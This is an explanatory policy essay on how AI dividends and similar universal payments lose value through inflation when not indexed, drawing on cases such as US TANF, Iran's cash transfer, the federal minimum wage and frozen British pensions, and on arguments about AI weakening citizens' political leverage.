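# How AI dividends could lose their value, and how indexation and law could protect them

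## What it means for a payment to lose its value

An AI dividend is a regular payment to every member of a population, funded by taxes on AI or by ownership of AI companies or other capital. It is similar to universal basic income, which Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, describes as regular, unconditional cash that gives everyone a basic level of security, whatever their job or wealth. The two differ mostly in where the money comes from. A payment can also count as an AI dividend even if it is much too small to live on.

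The usual argument for an AI dividend is that most people get their income by working, so if machines do more of the work, more of the income goes to whoever owns the machines. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, makes this argument in support of OpenAI's idea of a public wealth fund, which could pay its returns directly to citizens. US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would give the public half the equity in the largest American AI companies. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reported an estimate that the resulting fund would be worth around $7 trillion, and that a first annual dividend of 5% would come to $1,000 for everyone in the country.

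Suppose a government wrote a payment of $1,000 a year into law. Twenty years later, even if the law had not changed and every payment had arrived on time, the $1,000 could have lost nearly half its value. This is erosion, a fall in the value of a payment that happens without any decision to cut it.

Recipients can press for a higher amount, and their success depends on their bargaining power, meaning their ability to put pressure on those who set the payment by voting, striking, withholding taxes, leaving, suing or protesting. People who depend on an AI dividend because machines have taken over their work have no employer to strike against and pay little income tax. Children and many foreign residents cannot vote. The AI Pledge for Humanity, a campaign with more than 1,000 signatories, lists bargaining power among the things an unconditional income would give people. That is plausible for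 bargaining with employers, since people with another income can turn down a bad job. It is much less obvious that the income gives anyone power over the legislature that sets it. For now, most working-age adults in rich democracies still have jobs and votes, so this weakness is mostly a future problem.

### Where AI dividends stood in December 2026

No country had enacted an AI dividend by early December 2026, but Taiwan had come closest. In August President Lai Ching-te said that the 2027 budget would include NT$235.7 billion to pay everyone NT$10,000 (a little over US$300). He credited the growth of AI-related industries, according to Focus Taiwan's *Universal NT$10,000 cash handout to be included in 2027 budget* (2026). The opposition Kuomintang responded with a bill to pay twice as much, and the legislature passed it by 50 votes to 46 on 20 November, shortly before local elections. The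 act provided for NT$20,000 in cash to all nationals and would expire at the end of 2027, according to 台灣好新聞's *罕見「綠白合」無用 國民黨立院黨團強力過件「普發2萬」成功 立院三讀特別條例* (2026).

On 4 December Premier Cho Jung-tai refused to countersign the act. It cannot take effect without his signature, as 謝 (2026) explained before the decision in *12/6決定全民能否拿到普發現金兩萬！張惇涵重申三原則*. The government objected partly because of the cost, which 許 (2026), in *立院三讀通過普發2萬特別條例 卓榮泰決定不予副署 政院提三大理由*, reports as above NT$470 billion, against a usable surplus of NT$85.7 billion. The government's own NT$10,000 payment, which it calls an AI dividend, was still waiting for the legislature to pass the budget. Both plans were for a single payment, so neither would create an AI dividend in the strict sense.

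South Korea was at an earlier stage, with only a proposal. *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim, 2026) reported on 6 December that the chairman of the ruling Democratic Party had proposed a "national dividend" funded by the extra tax revenue from the semiconductor boom. But the government had already announced plans in August to put that revenue into a Future Fund of at least 100 trillion won for long-term investments (Jun, 2026, *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund*). The Sanders bill had not become law either, and *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (IANS, 2026) reports a warning from Congress's research service that companies or shareholders could challenge the compulsory transfer of shares as unconstitutional.

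One country, the Marshall Islands, pays a nationwide unconditional income, but the money does not come from AI (El Ciudadano, *Universal Basic Income Transitions from Concept to Reality*, 2026).

### Nominal, real and relative value

The nominal value of a payment is the amount of money printed on it. Its real value is what it buys, and its relative value is its size next to what people in general receive:

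real value = payment ÷ price index

relative value = payment ÷ average income

A price index measures the price of a typical basket of goods relative to its price in a base year. If the basket costs a third more ten years after the base year, the index has risen from 1 to about 1.33. Dividing a payment by the index gives its real value in base-year money. Statistical offices usually set the base year at 100 instead of 1, so their figures must be divided by 100 first.

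If a payment stays at $1,000 a year while prices rise by 3% a year, after ten years prices are 1.03¹⁰ = 1.344 times their starting level, and the payment buys what $744 ($1,000 ÷ 1.344) bought at the start. After 20 years, prices are 1.806 times their starting level and the payment buys what $554 did. After about 23 years, prices have doubled and the payment has lost half its value.

The obvious repair is to raise the payment in line with prices. After 20 years the nominal value is then $1,806 and the real value is still $1,000. But suppose that real income per head, meaning average income after taking out inflation, grows by 2% a year. Average income has then gone up by 1.03 × 1.02 each year and the payment only by 1.03, so the payment shrinks as a share of income by a factor of 1.02 every year. After 20 years that factor is 1.486, and the relative value has dropped by 33%. With a starting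 average income of $50,000 (a round number, for illustration) it looks like this:

| Year | Average income | Never raised: buys | Never raised: share of income | Raised with prices: nominal | Raised with prices: buys | Raised with prices: share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $1,000 | 2.00% | $1,000 | $1,000 | 2.00% |
| 10 | $81,900 | $744 | 1.22% | $1,344 | $1,000 | 1.64% |
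| 20 | $134,200 | $554 | 0.75% | $1,806 | $1,000 | 1.35% |

People disagree about whether the last column describes a loss. Those who see the payment as protection against hardship will say that nothing has gone wrong, because recipients can buy exactly what they could before. But the usual argument for an AI dividend is that everyone should share in what AI produces, and on that argument a payment that buys the same amount while the economy grows is failing at its purpose.

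A payment that only keeps up with prices loses relative value faster when average income grows faster. Two percent growth is ordinary for a rich country, but Knight (2026) notes in *Taiwan Will Pay Every Resident an AI Dividend of NT$10,000* that Taiwan's growth forecast for 2026 had just gone up to 11.05%. That pace is unlikely to last long. If average income did keep growing at that rate, such a payment would lose half its relative value in under seven years.

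Prices might also fall. Elon Musk has argued that AI will make output grow faster than the money supply and so cause deflation, according to 凤凰网's *AI夺走工作前，七套分蛋糕方案已开跑* (2026). If prices fell by 2% a year, a fixed $1,000 payment would buy about 50% more after 20 years. But if real incomes grew by 5% a year over the same period, the payment would still fall from 2% of average income to about 1.1%.

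### Raising the amount by decision or by rule

Uprating means increasing a payment. A legislature or minister can choose the new amount, or a rule can set it. Indexation is a rule that uprates a payment automatically in line with a published measure, such as prices, wages or output.

Under uprating by decision, a year of inaction at 3% inflation cuts a payment's real value by 2.9%, and the politicians responsible never have to vote for the loss. An indexed payment rises that year unless someone acts to hold it down.

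Governments that decide each payment separately sometimes raise the amount faster than a rule would. According to Knight, Taiwan made universal payments of NT$6,000 in 2023 and NT$10,000 in 2025, an increase of two thirds, which is far more than any price index would have given. But the 2027 payment could have been NT$10,000, NT$20,000 or nothing, depending on votes and signatures, and households cannot plan around that uncertainty.

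People designing a payment tend to argue about the rule, and the starting amount deserves as much attention. Indexation preserves whatever it begins with, including a figure that was too low. Compare $1,000 that rises with prices against $2,000 that nobody ever raises, again at 3% inflation. The flat $2,000 buys more each year for the first 23 years. Add up the purchasing power of all the payments so far, and the indexed one does not pull ahead until the 56th annual payment. Most recipients who were adults at the beginning would have done better with the badly designed scheme. (Their grandchildren would not, and a flat payment has nothing to stop it from shrinking further.)

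Inflation can also erode the starting amount before the first payment goes out. If a legislature writes $1,000 into law and payments begin four years later with no adjustment, the first payment buys what $888 bought in the year the law passed. An index that starts with the first payment will then hold its value at that lower level. The law can prevent this by stating the amount in the prices of a named year and applying the index from that year on.

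### How to check a claim of erosion

A claim that a payment has lost a quarter of its value depends on several choices about how to measure the change, and different choices can produce a different figure or even a gain.

The choice of starting year distorts measures of lost value the most. Suppose the payment stays at $1,000 through year 9, then the legislature raises it to $1,500 in year 10 and leaves it there. In year-0 money, the payment is worth $1,000 at the start, $766 in year 9, $1,116 in year 10 and $831 in year 20. By year 20 it has therefore lost 17% since it began, gained 8% since year 9 and lost 26% since year 10. All three figures are correct, but a critic of the government will be drawn to the change since year 10 and a minister to the change since year 9. An honest comparison uses like points in the cycle, such as two years that each come just after an increase. Showing the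 whole series year by year is better still.

Taiwan's payments have the same problem on a smaller scale. The NT$10,000 planned for 2027 is 67% more than the 2023 payment but the same as the 2025 payment, so any inflation since 2025 would reduce its real value. The payment would fall further relative to output, because growth of 11.05% in 2026 would by itself shrink it by about a tenth compared with the economy, even if prices did not change.

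A payment can also lose value for some recipients because a price index averages over a basket of goods that may differ from what they buy. Suppose rents rise by 5% a year and all other prices by 2%. A household that spends a third of its money on rent faces inflation of 3%, and one that spends two thirds on rent faces 4%. After 20 years, a fixed payment of $1,000 buys what $554 bought at the start for the first household, and what $456 bought for the second. Indexing the payment to the 3% average raises it to $1,806, but for the second household that buys only what about $824 bought at the start, even though the official figures will show no erosion.

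Measuring relative value involves a similar choice, and AI could make that choice matter a lot. "Average income" might mean output per head, average wages or the median household's income. These have often moved roughly together, but they will stop doing so if Gardels is right that growth is becoming disconnected from jobs and pay. In an extreme case, output per head might grow by 2% a year in real terms while real wages do not grow at all. After 20 years, a price-indexed payment would have kept its full value relative to wages but lost about a third of its value relative to output per head.

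Some arithmetic mistakes are common when measuring how much value a payment has lost. If prices have risen by 81% over 20 years, a flat payment has lost 45% of its real value, not 81%, because 1 ÷ 1.81 is about 0.55. Total spending is a poor measure of what each person gets, because it rises with the number of recipients even when the payment does not. Comparing annual amounts can also miss years without a payment. Taiwan made no universal payment in 2024, so a comparison of the 2023 and 2025 amounts leaves out a year in which people got nothing.

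Finally, a payment loses its value in this sense only if nobody decided on the fall. If a legislature votes to reduce $1,000 to $800, that is a cut, and there is a record of who voted for it. Some cases are mixed, such as when a government suspends an indexation rule for one year "temporarily" and never makes up the difference. The government decided on the first year's loss, but the loss in each later year happens without a decision. It is best to report the two parts separately. At 3% inflation, a one-year freeze reduces the payment's real value by 2.9%, and the loss continues in every later payment unless an increase restores it.

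## What happened to payments that no rule raised

Governments have left some payments unadjusted for a decade or more. The US has funded cash aid to poor families with a federal grant that has stayed the same size for 30 years, and Iran paid most of its population the same monthly sum for more than eleven years. The US federal minimum wage and the pensions that Britain freezes for people living in certain countries are also useful comparisons, although neither is quite like an AI dividend.

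### Cash aid to poor American families

Until 1996, the US federal government matched without limit what states spent on Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), which gave cash to poor families with children. Congress then replaced AFDC with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), a block grant that gives states a fixed sum and wide discretion over how to spend it. The total was $16.5 billion a year, and each state's share depended on what it had received in the early 1990s. Congress intended to fix these amounts only until 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) Block Grant* (2026). It never agreed on a full renewal, so it has kept extending the old figures. The current extension runs out on 31 December 2026.

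The Congressional Research Service estimates in *The Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) Block Grant* that inflation cut the grant's value by 49% between 1997 and 2024. The loss per poor child was larger in some states, because the grant is a fixed total and their number of poor children has grown. Nevada, for example, has 50% more poor children than in 1997 and about 65% less money for each of them after inflation (Lower-Basch and Burnside 2026, *TANF 101*). If a law fixed the total budget of an AI dividend instead of the amount per person, each payment would likewise shrink as the number of recipients grew.

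Congress added temporary funds in two emergencies, $5 billion in 2009 and $1 billion in 2021. In 1996 it had also created extra grants for 17 states with low funding or fast-growing populations, but it let them expire in 2011.

The federal TANF grant goes to states, and each state decides how much a family gets. Social Security pensions have risen automatically with prices since 1975, but Congress put no such rule into TANF. Between 1996 and 2026, the real value of TANF benefits fell in 43 states, according to *Congress, States Have Eroded TANF Programs for 30 Years* by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington research institute that argues for higher benefits. Thirteen of those states had cut benefits or never raised them, and their benefits lost about 53% or more of their real value. The other 30 raised benefits by less than prices rose, and their benefits lost 25% on average.

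States let inflation erode welfare benefits long before 1996. *Aid to Families with Dependent Children*, a compilation by ASPE, the US health department's planning and evaluation office, lists each state's maximum benefit for a family of three from 1970 to 1996. Every state raised the nominal amount over that period, but the real value fell in every state, by a median of 45% and by 67% in Texas. The federal government was then matching state spending without limit, so TANF's later cap on federal funding can't fully explain the erosion.

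The table puts these older figures next to the 2026 benefits in *A 50-State Comparison of TANF Benefit Amounts* (National Center for Children in Poverty, 2026). The last column is approximate and assumes that money has lost 53% of its value since 1996, which is CBPP's figure for the loss in value of benefits that never changed.

| State | 1970, monthly | 1996, monthly | 2026, monthly | 1970 in 1996 money | 2026 in 1996 money |
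|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | $89 | $204 | $204 | $343 | about $95 |
| Georgia | $107 | $280 | $280 | $412 | about $130 |
| Kentucky | $147 | $262 | $341 | $566 | about $160 |
| Texas | $148 | $188 | $405 | $570 | about $190 |
| New Jersey | $302 | $424 | $599 | $1,163 | about $280 |
| New Hampshire | $262 | $550 | $1,329 | $1,009 | about $625 |

Arkansas's current maximum benefit, $204, was already in place in January 1990. New Jersey was one of the most generous states in 1970 and has raised its benefit several times since, yet the benefit has lost about three quarters of its real value, more than Georgia's. Texas's benefit lost two thirds of its real value between 1970 and 1996 and has held steady since. Texas now ties the benefit to 17% of the federal poverty line (Tran 2026, *By indexing TANF benefits to inflation, states can keep families from falling*), so its rule protects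 the value that was left after those losses.

Kentucky kept its benefit at $262 until 2023, then doubled it to $524, which restored roughly its 1996 value. In November 2025 the state cut it to $341, and CBPP reports that officials justified the cut by citing the cost of foster care. The benefit is now worth less in real terms than in 1996. Officials had to announce and defend the 2025 cut, but inflation had reduced the benefit's value for 27 years without any such decision.

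These figures overstate what families lost overall. Most families also get food stamps, which the federal government adjusts for food prices. The median state's cash benefit fell by 45% in real terms from 1981 to 2013, but cash and food aid together fell by only 19%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TANF* (2014). Families also became smaller, so the average AFDC payment fell less per person (24%) than per family (45%) between 1970 and 1996.

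The share of poor families receiving cash aid has also fallen, which the benefit rate doesn't show. In 1996, 68 of every 100 poor families with children received cash aid, and in 2023, 21 did. Work requirements and time limits explain much of the drop. Erosion also contributed, because a lower benefit usually comes with a lower income limit, and Lower-Basch and Burnside point out that fewer families then qualify.

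CBPP's *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) at 26* cites an estimate that the total real value of cash aid fell by 78% between 1993 and 2016. By that estimate, over half of the fall came from families who needed the aid but no longer got it, over a quarter from lower benefits, and about a fifth from reduced need.

Meanwhile, states moved the money elsewhere. Cash aid took 71% of spending when TANF began and less than a quarter in 2024. Arkansas and Mississippi each spent 1.9% on basic cash aid. Nationally, states put 17% into child care that year, about 11% into tax credits and 8% into child welfare services, which include foster care. Arizona spent 69% on child welfare. Much of this spending helps poor families, though not necessarily the poorest, since most of the tax credits go only to people with earnings. Some of it paid for things states already had a duty to fund.

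The shrinking federal grant does not fully explain the fall in benefits. About 4.6 million families received AFDC in 1996, and fewer than 924,000 received TANF assistance in December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PRWORA at 30* (2026). The federal grant per family on the rolls therefore rose from around $3,600 a year to around $17,800, more than doubling even after inflation. States also held almost $8 billion in unspent grant money at the end of fiscal 2024. Tennessee alone had about $675 million, three and a half years' worth of its grant. Many states could have afforded to restore their benefits, at least for some years, but they might have had to take money back from child care or foster care.

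Protecting an AI dividend's fund is therefore not enough to protect the payment. Even if a legislature indexed every dollar going into the fund, recipients could still lose if the law let someone else decide how much of it reaches them.

### Iran's transfer to nearly everyone

Iran came closer to a national basic income than any other large country. In December 2010 its government cut subsidies on fuel and bread and began paying people cash instead. Each person received 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45 (Haji Hosseini and Bilo, 2022, *Social protection in Iran*). The government had planned to pay only poorer households but could not run a working means test, so in 2011 the money went to 73 million people, about 90% of the population.

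No government raised that sum until May 2022. Sinaiee (2025), in *As economy struggles, Pezeshkian eyes reining in cash handouts*, puts the payment at about $15 by August 2013, and by 2021 it was worth about $1.50, a fall of about 90%.

Iranians do most of their shopping in rials, though, and sanctions drove up the price of a dollar faster than the price of bread or rent, so the exchange rate exaggerates what recipients lost. The Economic Research Forum's *Poverty reduction efforts in Iran* measures the loss at domestic prices and finds that the payment lost almost half its value between 2011/12 and 2015/16. The World Bank's consumer price index for Iran rose roughly tenfold between 2010 and 2021. By that measure, the payment kept about a tenth of its purchasing power at home, compared with a thirtieth in dollars. Both losses are severe, but the domestic figure is the better one for comparing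 Iran with another country's scheme.

The payment's loss of value made people poorer. The Economic Research Forum estimates that the payment initially cut the share of Iranians in poverty from 22.5% to 10.6%. In 2011/12 the poverty rate was 11.3 percentage points lower than it would have been without the payment, but by 2015/16 the difference was only 6.4 points. Rural poverty rose from 20.6% back to 31.1%. The reform caused part of the inflation, because removing the energy subsidies raised prices immediately. The payment was supposed to compensate people for higher prices, but the law had no provision for raising it as prices rose.

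Later governments mostly tried to shorten the list of recipients. Hassan Rouhani's administration, in office from 2013 to 2021, tried several times to remove richer households but failed, partly because it had no reliable tax data. In late 2019 a sharp rise in fuel prices set off widespread unrest, and the government added a second payment for about 60 million people. A person living alone got 550,000 rials, just over $4 at the time, and larger families got less per person. The original payment stayed at 455,000 rials for over eleven years, but many recipients also got the second one.

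In May 2022 President Ebrahim Raisi's government ended a cheap exchange rate for food imports and restructured the payments. The poorest 30% got 4 million rials a month, the next 60% got 3 million, and the richest 10% got nothing. Even the highest payment bought less than the original had in 2010, because it was less than nine times as large and prices had already risen about tenfold by 2021.

The new payment was not indexed either, and *Challenges for Food Subsidy Reform* (Tajmazinani, 2024) lists this among the reform's main flaws. By April 2025 the two rates had fallen from roughly $14 and $11 to about $5 and $3.74.

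In January 2026 the government changed the scheme again. Monthly support would rise from 3 million to 10 million rials, paid as card credit for essential goods only, according to News On AIR's *Iran government triples subsidies to meet people's needs* (2026), a report from India's public broadcaster. It gives the amounts per household, although Haji Hosseini and Bilo and Sinaiee treat the earlier 3 million as per person. At that month's open-market exchange rate, 10 million rials was worth about $7. A separate payment of 1 million rials would rise with inflation and was Iran's first indexed payment. Most of the support was still fixed, however, and official inflation was above 40%. At 40% inflation, a fixed 10 million rials loses 29% of its value in a year.

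### The US federal minimum wage

The federal minimum wage last rose in July 2009, to $7.25 an hour. By July 2025 consumer prices had risen by 50%, so the minimum had lost a third of its real value. It would have had to be about $10.90 to buy as much as it did in 2009. Congress had earlier left the rate at $5.15 from 1997 to 2007.

In 2019 the House of Representatives passed a bill to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 in steps and then have it follow median wages, but the Senate never voted on the bill. In March 2021 the Senate rejected a $15 minimum by 58 votes to 42, although the president supported it and Democrats narrowly controlled both chambers.

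Employers pay the minimum wage, so it costs the Treasury very little. Saving public money therefore can't explain why the minimum wage eroded, though it is one of the obvious explanations for what happened to TANF benefits. Opponents of an increase can also argue that employers might hire fewer people at a higher wage, an argument that doesn't apply to a cash payment. Economists still disagree about how large that effect is.

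The federal minimum wage's loss of value also overstates how much workers lost, because thirty states have set higher minimums, many of them indexed, and competition for workers has raised wages at the bottom. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that in 2023 only about 1% of hourly workers earned $7.25 or less. No market would push up an AI dividend, so its recipients would get only the amount set in law. The minimum wage is therefore weak evidence about the hardship a fixed payment causes, but better evidence about legislatures, which can leave an amount unchanged for 17 years even when most of the affected workers can vote.

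### British pensions frozen abroad

Britain raises its state pension every year, but some pensioners living overseas never get the increase. Someone who retires to Australia, Canada, New Zealand, South Africa or India keeps the amount that applied when they left Britain, or when they first claimed if that was later. Pensioners in the United States and the European Union do get the increase, because Britain's agreements with those places provide for it. Somewhat under half a million people have pensions frozen in this way.

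A person who first claimed the full British basic pension in Canada in 2000 still receives £67.50 a week, while the same pension in Britain is £184.90 in 2026–27. Prices have roughly doubled since 2000, so the frozen pension has lost about half its real value. The rest of the gap exists because Britain has raised pensions at home faster than prices. The frozen amount also depends on when a person claimed, so someone with the same contribution record who first claimed in Canada in 2010 still receives £97.65.

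This case fits the definition of erosion less well than the others, because ministers decide on the freeze and renew it in regulations each year. But nobody decides how much a particular pensioner loses. That depends on inflation and on how long the person lives.

Annette Carson, who had moved to South Africa, challenged the freeze as discrimination. She had paid full national insurance contributions, the payroll charges that entitle people to the pension. The British courts ruled against her, finally in the House of Lords in 2005, and she and twelve other pensioners then went to the European Court of Human Rights. In March 2010 the court's highest panel, the Grand Chamber, also ruled against them, by eleven votes to six.

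The pensioners relied on the European Convention's ban on discrimination together with its protection of property. The court accepted that treating people differently because of where they live can be discrimination, but only if the people being compared are in similar situations. The majority held that these pensioners were not in a similar situation to those in Britain. It saw national insurance as funding a whole system of social benefits, designed mainly for people living in the country, and not as individual savings. It also thought living costs, growth and exchange rates vary too much between countries for a fair comparison. As for pensioners in treaty countries, the majority thought a state would have little reason to sign such agreements if it then had to extend the same terms to everyone. The dissenting judges thought a full contribution record made the applicants comparable.

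People who had paid in for decades could not get the increases through that court, so recipients of an AI dividend, who would have paid in nothing, could hardly expect to succeed with the same argument. Drafters should therefore specify what happens to the payments of people who move abroad, because otherwise a later minister can decide it by regulation.

British governments of both main parties have kept the freeze. Parliament also applied it to the new state pension it created for people retiring from April 2016. Pensioners who return to live in Britain go up to the current rate but get no compensation for the increases they missed.

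### What the cases share, and how they mislead

In all four cases the authorities kept paying the official amount while its value fell. Any increases tended to follow a burst of inflation or a political crisis. Fifteen US states and the District of Columbia raised TANF benefits in the year to July 2022, when inflation reached 9.1%, according to CBPP's *Increases in TANF Cash Benefit Levels Are Critical to Help Families*. Iran's second payment followed the fuel unrest. None of these increases paid people back for earlier losses, and some didn't last. If a government promises to catch up later, recipients may still lose money in the years in between.

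But these cases are famous, and appear in this section, because the payments eroded. They show that erosion can continue for decades, but not how often it happens or how fast a typical payment loses value. Tran's claim that erosion is "a near-certainty" without indexation goes somewhat too far. ASPE's figures show that average AFDC benefits roughly kept up with inflation from 1981 to 1989, though no federal rule required it, and Taiwan has raised its universal payment by discretionary decision.

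A better test is to see what happened to a whole class of payments. CBPP's *History Shows That Block-Granting Low-Income Programs Leads to Large Funding Declines* does this for 15 American block grants, mostly for housing, health and social services, using a Congressional Research Service list. Their combined funding fell by 28% in real terms between 2000 and 2025, and the median grant lost 20%. TANF lost 49% over a similar period. A designer planning a payment with no indexation should probably assume a loss nearer to the median, and treat TANF and Iran as examples of what can happen when inflation is high or nobody acts for a very long time.

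## Why governments let some payments erode

A payment can erode even under a government that does not oppose it. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, called this policy drift, in which a policy's rules stay the same but its effects change because circumstances do. He wanted to explain why Americans had less and less protection against lost income and medical bills from the 1970s on, even though opponents of the big social programmes had mostly failed to cut them.

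### How a payment shrinks without a vote

Suppose the United States paid everyone a flat $1,000 a year, again with 3% inflation. The payment would have to rise by $30 in the first year to keep up. Hardly anyone would protest over $30, but with about 340 million Americans, leaving the payment alone would save the government around $10 billion a year without a vote. Tax revenue would keep rising with prices, because people and companies earn and spend in current dollars.

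After ten years, restoring the payment's original buying power would take another $344 a person, or about $117 billion a year. The bill would look like a large new programme, because budget offices usually compare a bill's cost with spending under existing law, which would still set the payment at $1,000. Supporters would need to win over the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators, and the president. Opponents could block the bill at any one of those points and truthfully tell voters that they had never cut the payment.

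Voters seldom press governments to raise a payment that is losing value. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, point out that it is hard to make people angry about inaction, because the complaint compares what happened with something that didn't. Activists and politicians have to draw that comparison for them, but the change is so slow that they often notice it late. By then, the people who gain from it may be too powerful to defeat. Galvin and Hacker conclude that this kind of drift is most likely where parties are polarised, where many people or bodies can veto a change, and where a policy has no way of updating automatically. People drafting an AI dividend can do little about the first two conditions, but they can include a rule for updating the payment.

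Sometimes the inaction is deliberate. Hacker's clearest example is a clause in a 1974 law on workplace benefits that almost nobody noticed at the time. It exempted employers from state insurance rules if they paid their workers' medical claims directly. Companies rushed to set up such plans, and after that they only had to stop Congress from changing the clause, which they did. Meanwhile, the share of workers with health insurance from their own employer fell from 66% in 1979 to 54% in 1998, mostly because medical costs rose faster than wages, and the clause prevented states from doing much about it. An AI dividend could acquire similar opponents, such as the companies whose taxes pay for it. It could also erode without opponents, since Galvin and Hacker note that politicians may have other priorities.

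People who lose from drift do respond, usually by adding a new policy alongside the old one they can't change. American states did this with their own minimum wages, and Iran did it with its second payment. These additions can help a lot, but they will also lose value unless they have their own rule for increases.

### The power to block and the power to win

Political scientists who study pensions distinguish negative power, the ability to stop a cut, from positive power, the ability to get an improvement. A group can have a lot of one and little of the other.

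Pensioners in rich countries have a lot of power to block cuts. The Dutch Christian Democrats lost heavily in the 1994 election after proposing to freeze the basic pension for four years, and no Dutch government has tried to cut it directly since. In Canada in the 1980s and 1990s, governments of both main parties tried to cut the basic old-age pension and its supplement for poorer pensioners, and gave up. A later Conservative government passed a law raising the eligibility age by two years, but the next Liberal government reversed it.

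Yet the share of older Canadians living on less than half the median income rose by about seven percentage points between 2000 and 2018. Both benefits rise with prices, and other people's incomes grew faster than that. More pensioners were also immigrants who hadn't lived in Canada long enough for a full pension. Cuts explain little of the increase. Parliament raised the supplement several times, but not by enough to prevent the increase. Something similar happened in Sweden, where the share rose by about five points. Other people's power to stop cuts also protected poor pensioners in these countries, but those pensioners struggled to get the rules changed when their own circumstances changed.

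Hacker contrasts the pensioners who organised around Social Security with Americans on cash aid, who had little power and were too fragmented to unite against the 1996 welfare law.

The best argument for indexation doesn't depend on AI. Without an indexation rule, recipients need enough political power to win increases year after year, or their payments lose value. With a rule, they only need enough power to stop the government from suspending it, which a group of moderate political strength can often do.

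Stagnant low wages may help explain low benefits, along with weak bargaining power. Cantillon, Parolin and Collado (2018), in *Rising Inequalities and Welfare Generosity*, studied minimum incomes in 15 EU countries and the United States. Governments want people to be better off in work than out of it, so the lowest wages limit what they will pay people without jobs. When low wages stagnate, a government can raise benefits only by weakening the incentive to work or by spending more to top up low pay. Low wages had stagnated or fallen relative to the median since at least 2000, and Cantillon and colleagues argue that this held benefits down whoever was in power. They also found very large differences between countries, so governments still had considerable choice.

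That ceiling should matter less for an AI dividend. People would keep the dividend when they took a job, so raising it wouldn't narrow the income gap between working and not working. A large dividend might still lead some people to work less, and opponents would argue that it does. If there were few jobs to take, the case for keeping benefits below wages would mostly disappear. Bargaining power would then have more influence on the dividend's value than it has on the value of benefits today.

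### What AI could take away

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments have served their citizens partly because they needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight in their armies. This made it worthwhile to educate people and give them political rights. Even dictators needed police and soldiers, who could refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments responsive, although it gets less attention because no state has ever been without it.

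AI could gradually remove governments' dependence on their citizens. If machines do most of the work, a strike costs employers little. If AI companies pay most of the taxes, a government loses little revenue when its citizens get poorer. Surveillance and autonomous weapons would let a government rely on fewer police and soldiers and prevent protests more easily.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a state that relies on revenue from AI to one that relies on oil. They expect governments to stop investing in people who no longer bring in money. Even a well-meaning government might hold back, they add, because a country that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind countries that didn't. They also suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes. It was 11.5% in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas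 Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil. If the corporate share in ordinary rich countries climbs towards figures like Norway's, the shift they describe is under way.

An AI dividend could make the imbalance worse, according to Kulveit and colleagues. It would replace lost wages, but people would then depend on the state for their living while the state depended on them for very little, so economic influence would shift from citizens to the government.

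Drago and Laine, and Kulveit and colleagues, mostly worry about governments that neglect or repress their people. But payments could also erode under a government that was merely indifferent and had other uses for the money. It could keep sending them on time without ever raising them, and there would be no single event to protest. This is probably the version of the argument that is most plausible for a democracy, because the government would never have to take anything away.

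It is unclear how likely this is. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the breakdown of democratic institutions as an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and more freedom. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that technical progress will continue uninterrupted. Recent progress has made that assumption look fairly safe. It is harder to know how long a state with very capable AI would still need its citizens' taxes and cooperation, and no country has reached that point.

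### A promise made under pressure

People might win a generous dividend while they still had leverage and lose it afterwards. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) studied this problem in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, where they asked why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to poorer people who would then tax them. Paying people to stay calm would have been cheaper, because the elites could have stopped paying later. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) discussed the problem when it awarded Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson the economics prize.

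In their model, a rich minority governs a poor majority. In some years the poor are able to mount a revolution, and in others they aren't. The rich pay in the dangerous years and pay nothing in the safe ones, and the poor know this in advance. The value of a promised payment therefore depends on how often the danger returns. Let q be the chance that any given year is dangerous, and β the value people put on money next year relative to money now. When the rich make the promise in a dangerous year,

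value of the promise ÷ value of a permanent guarantee = 1 − β(1 − q)

With a discount factor (β) of 0.95, a guaranteed $1,000 a year is worth $20,000 today. If the government pays this year but in later years pays only when the year is dangerous, and one year in ten is dangerous, the promise is worth $2,900. That is this year's $1,000 plus the discounted value of a one-in-ten chance of $1,000 in every later year. If half of all years are dangerous, the promise is worth $10,500.

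If the poor would be better off revolting than accepting even the largest payment the rich could make, the rich have to extend the vote. Poor voters are then the majority and set the tax themselves every year, so the payments no longer depend on the threat of revolt. Oddly, a well-organised poor population is less likely to get the vote, because a frequent threat of revolt makes the rich's promises to keep paying believable. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this is one reason Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state.

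*Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected the proposition that sets out when elites choose each course, so the exact dividing line deserves little weight. The $2,900 figure follows from the assumption that the rich pay only when threatened, and doesn't depend on that line. That assumption is too bleak for most real governments. When Acemoglu and Robinson let people's choices depend on how others had behaved in the past, temporary payments prevented revolution in more cases, though not all.

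In the model, AI dividend payments would be secure in a democracy because the recipients already have the vote. But this assumes that nobody can take the vote away, on the grounds that doing so is difficult once political parties exist. People who accept the argument about lost leverage and people who don't disagree in large part about whether AI would make taking the vote away easier.

A government can also let a fixed dividend lose value without breaking its promise, which the model doesn't account for. Suppose a wave of layoffs led to protests, and the government responded by promising everyone $1,000 a year for life. After the protests ended, it could keep paying $1,000 a year while inflation halved the payment's real value.

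In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a tax on tokens, the units in which companies bill for the use of AI. They argue that governments should pass taxes like this before losing their reasons to look after their citizens. By the same reasoning, governments would also need to set the rule for raising a dividend early.

### Weak groups whose payments held up

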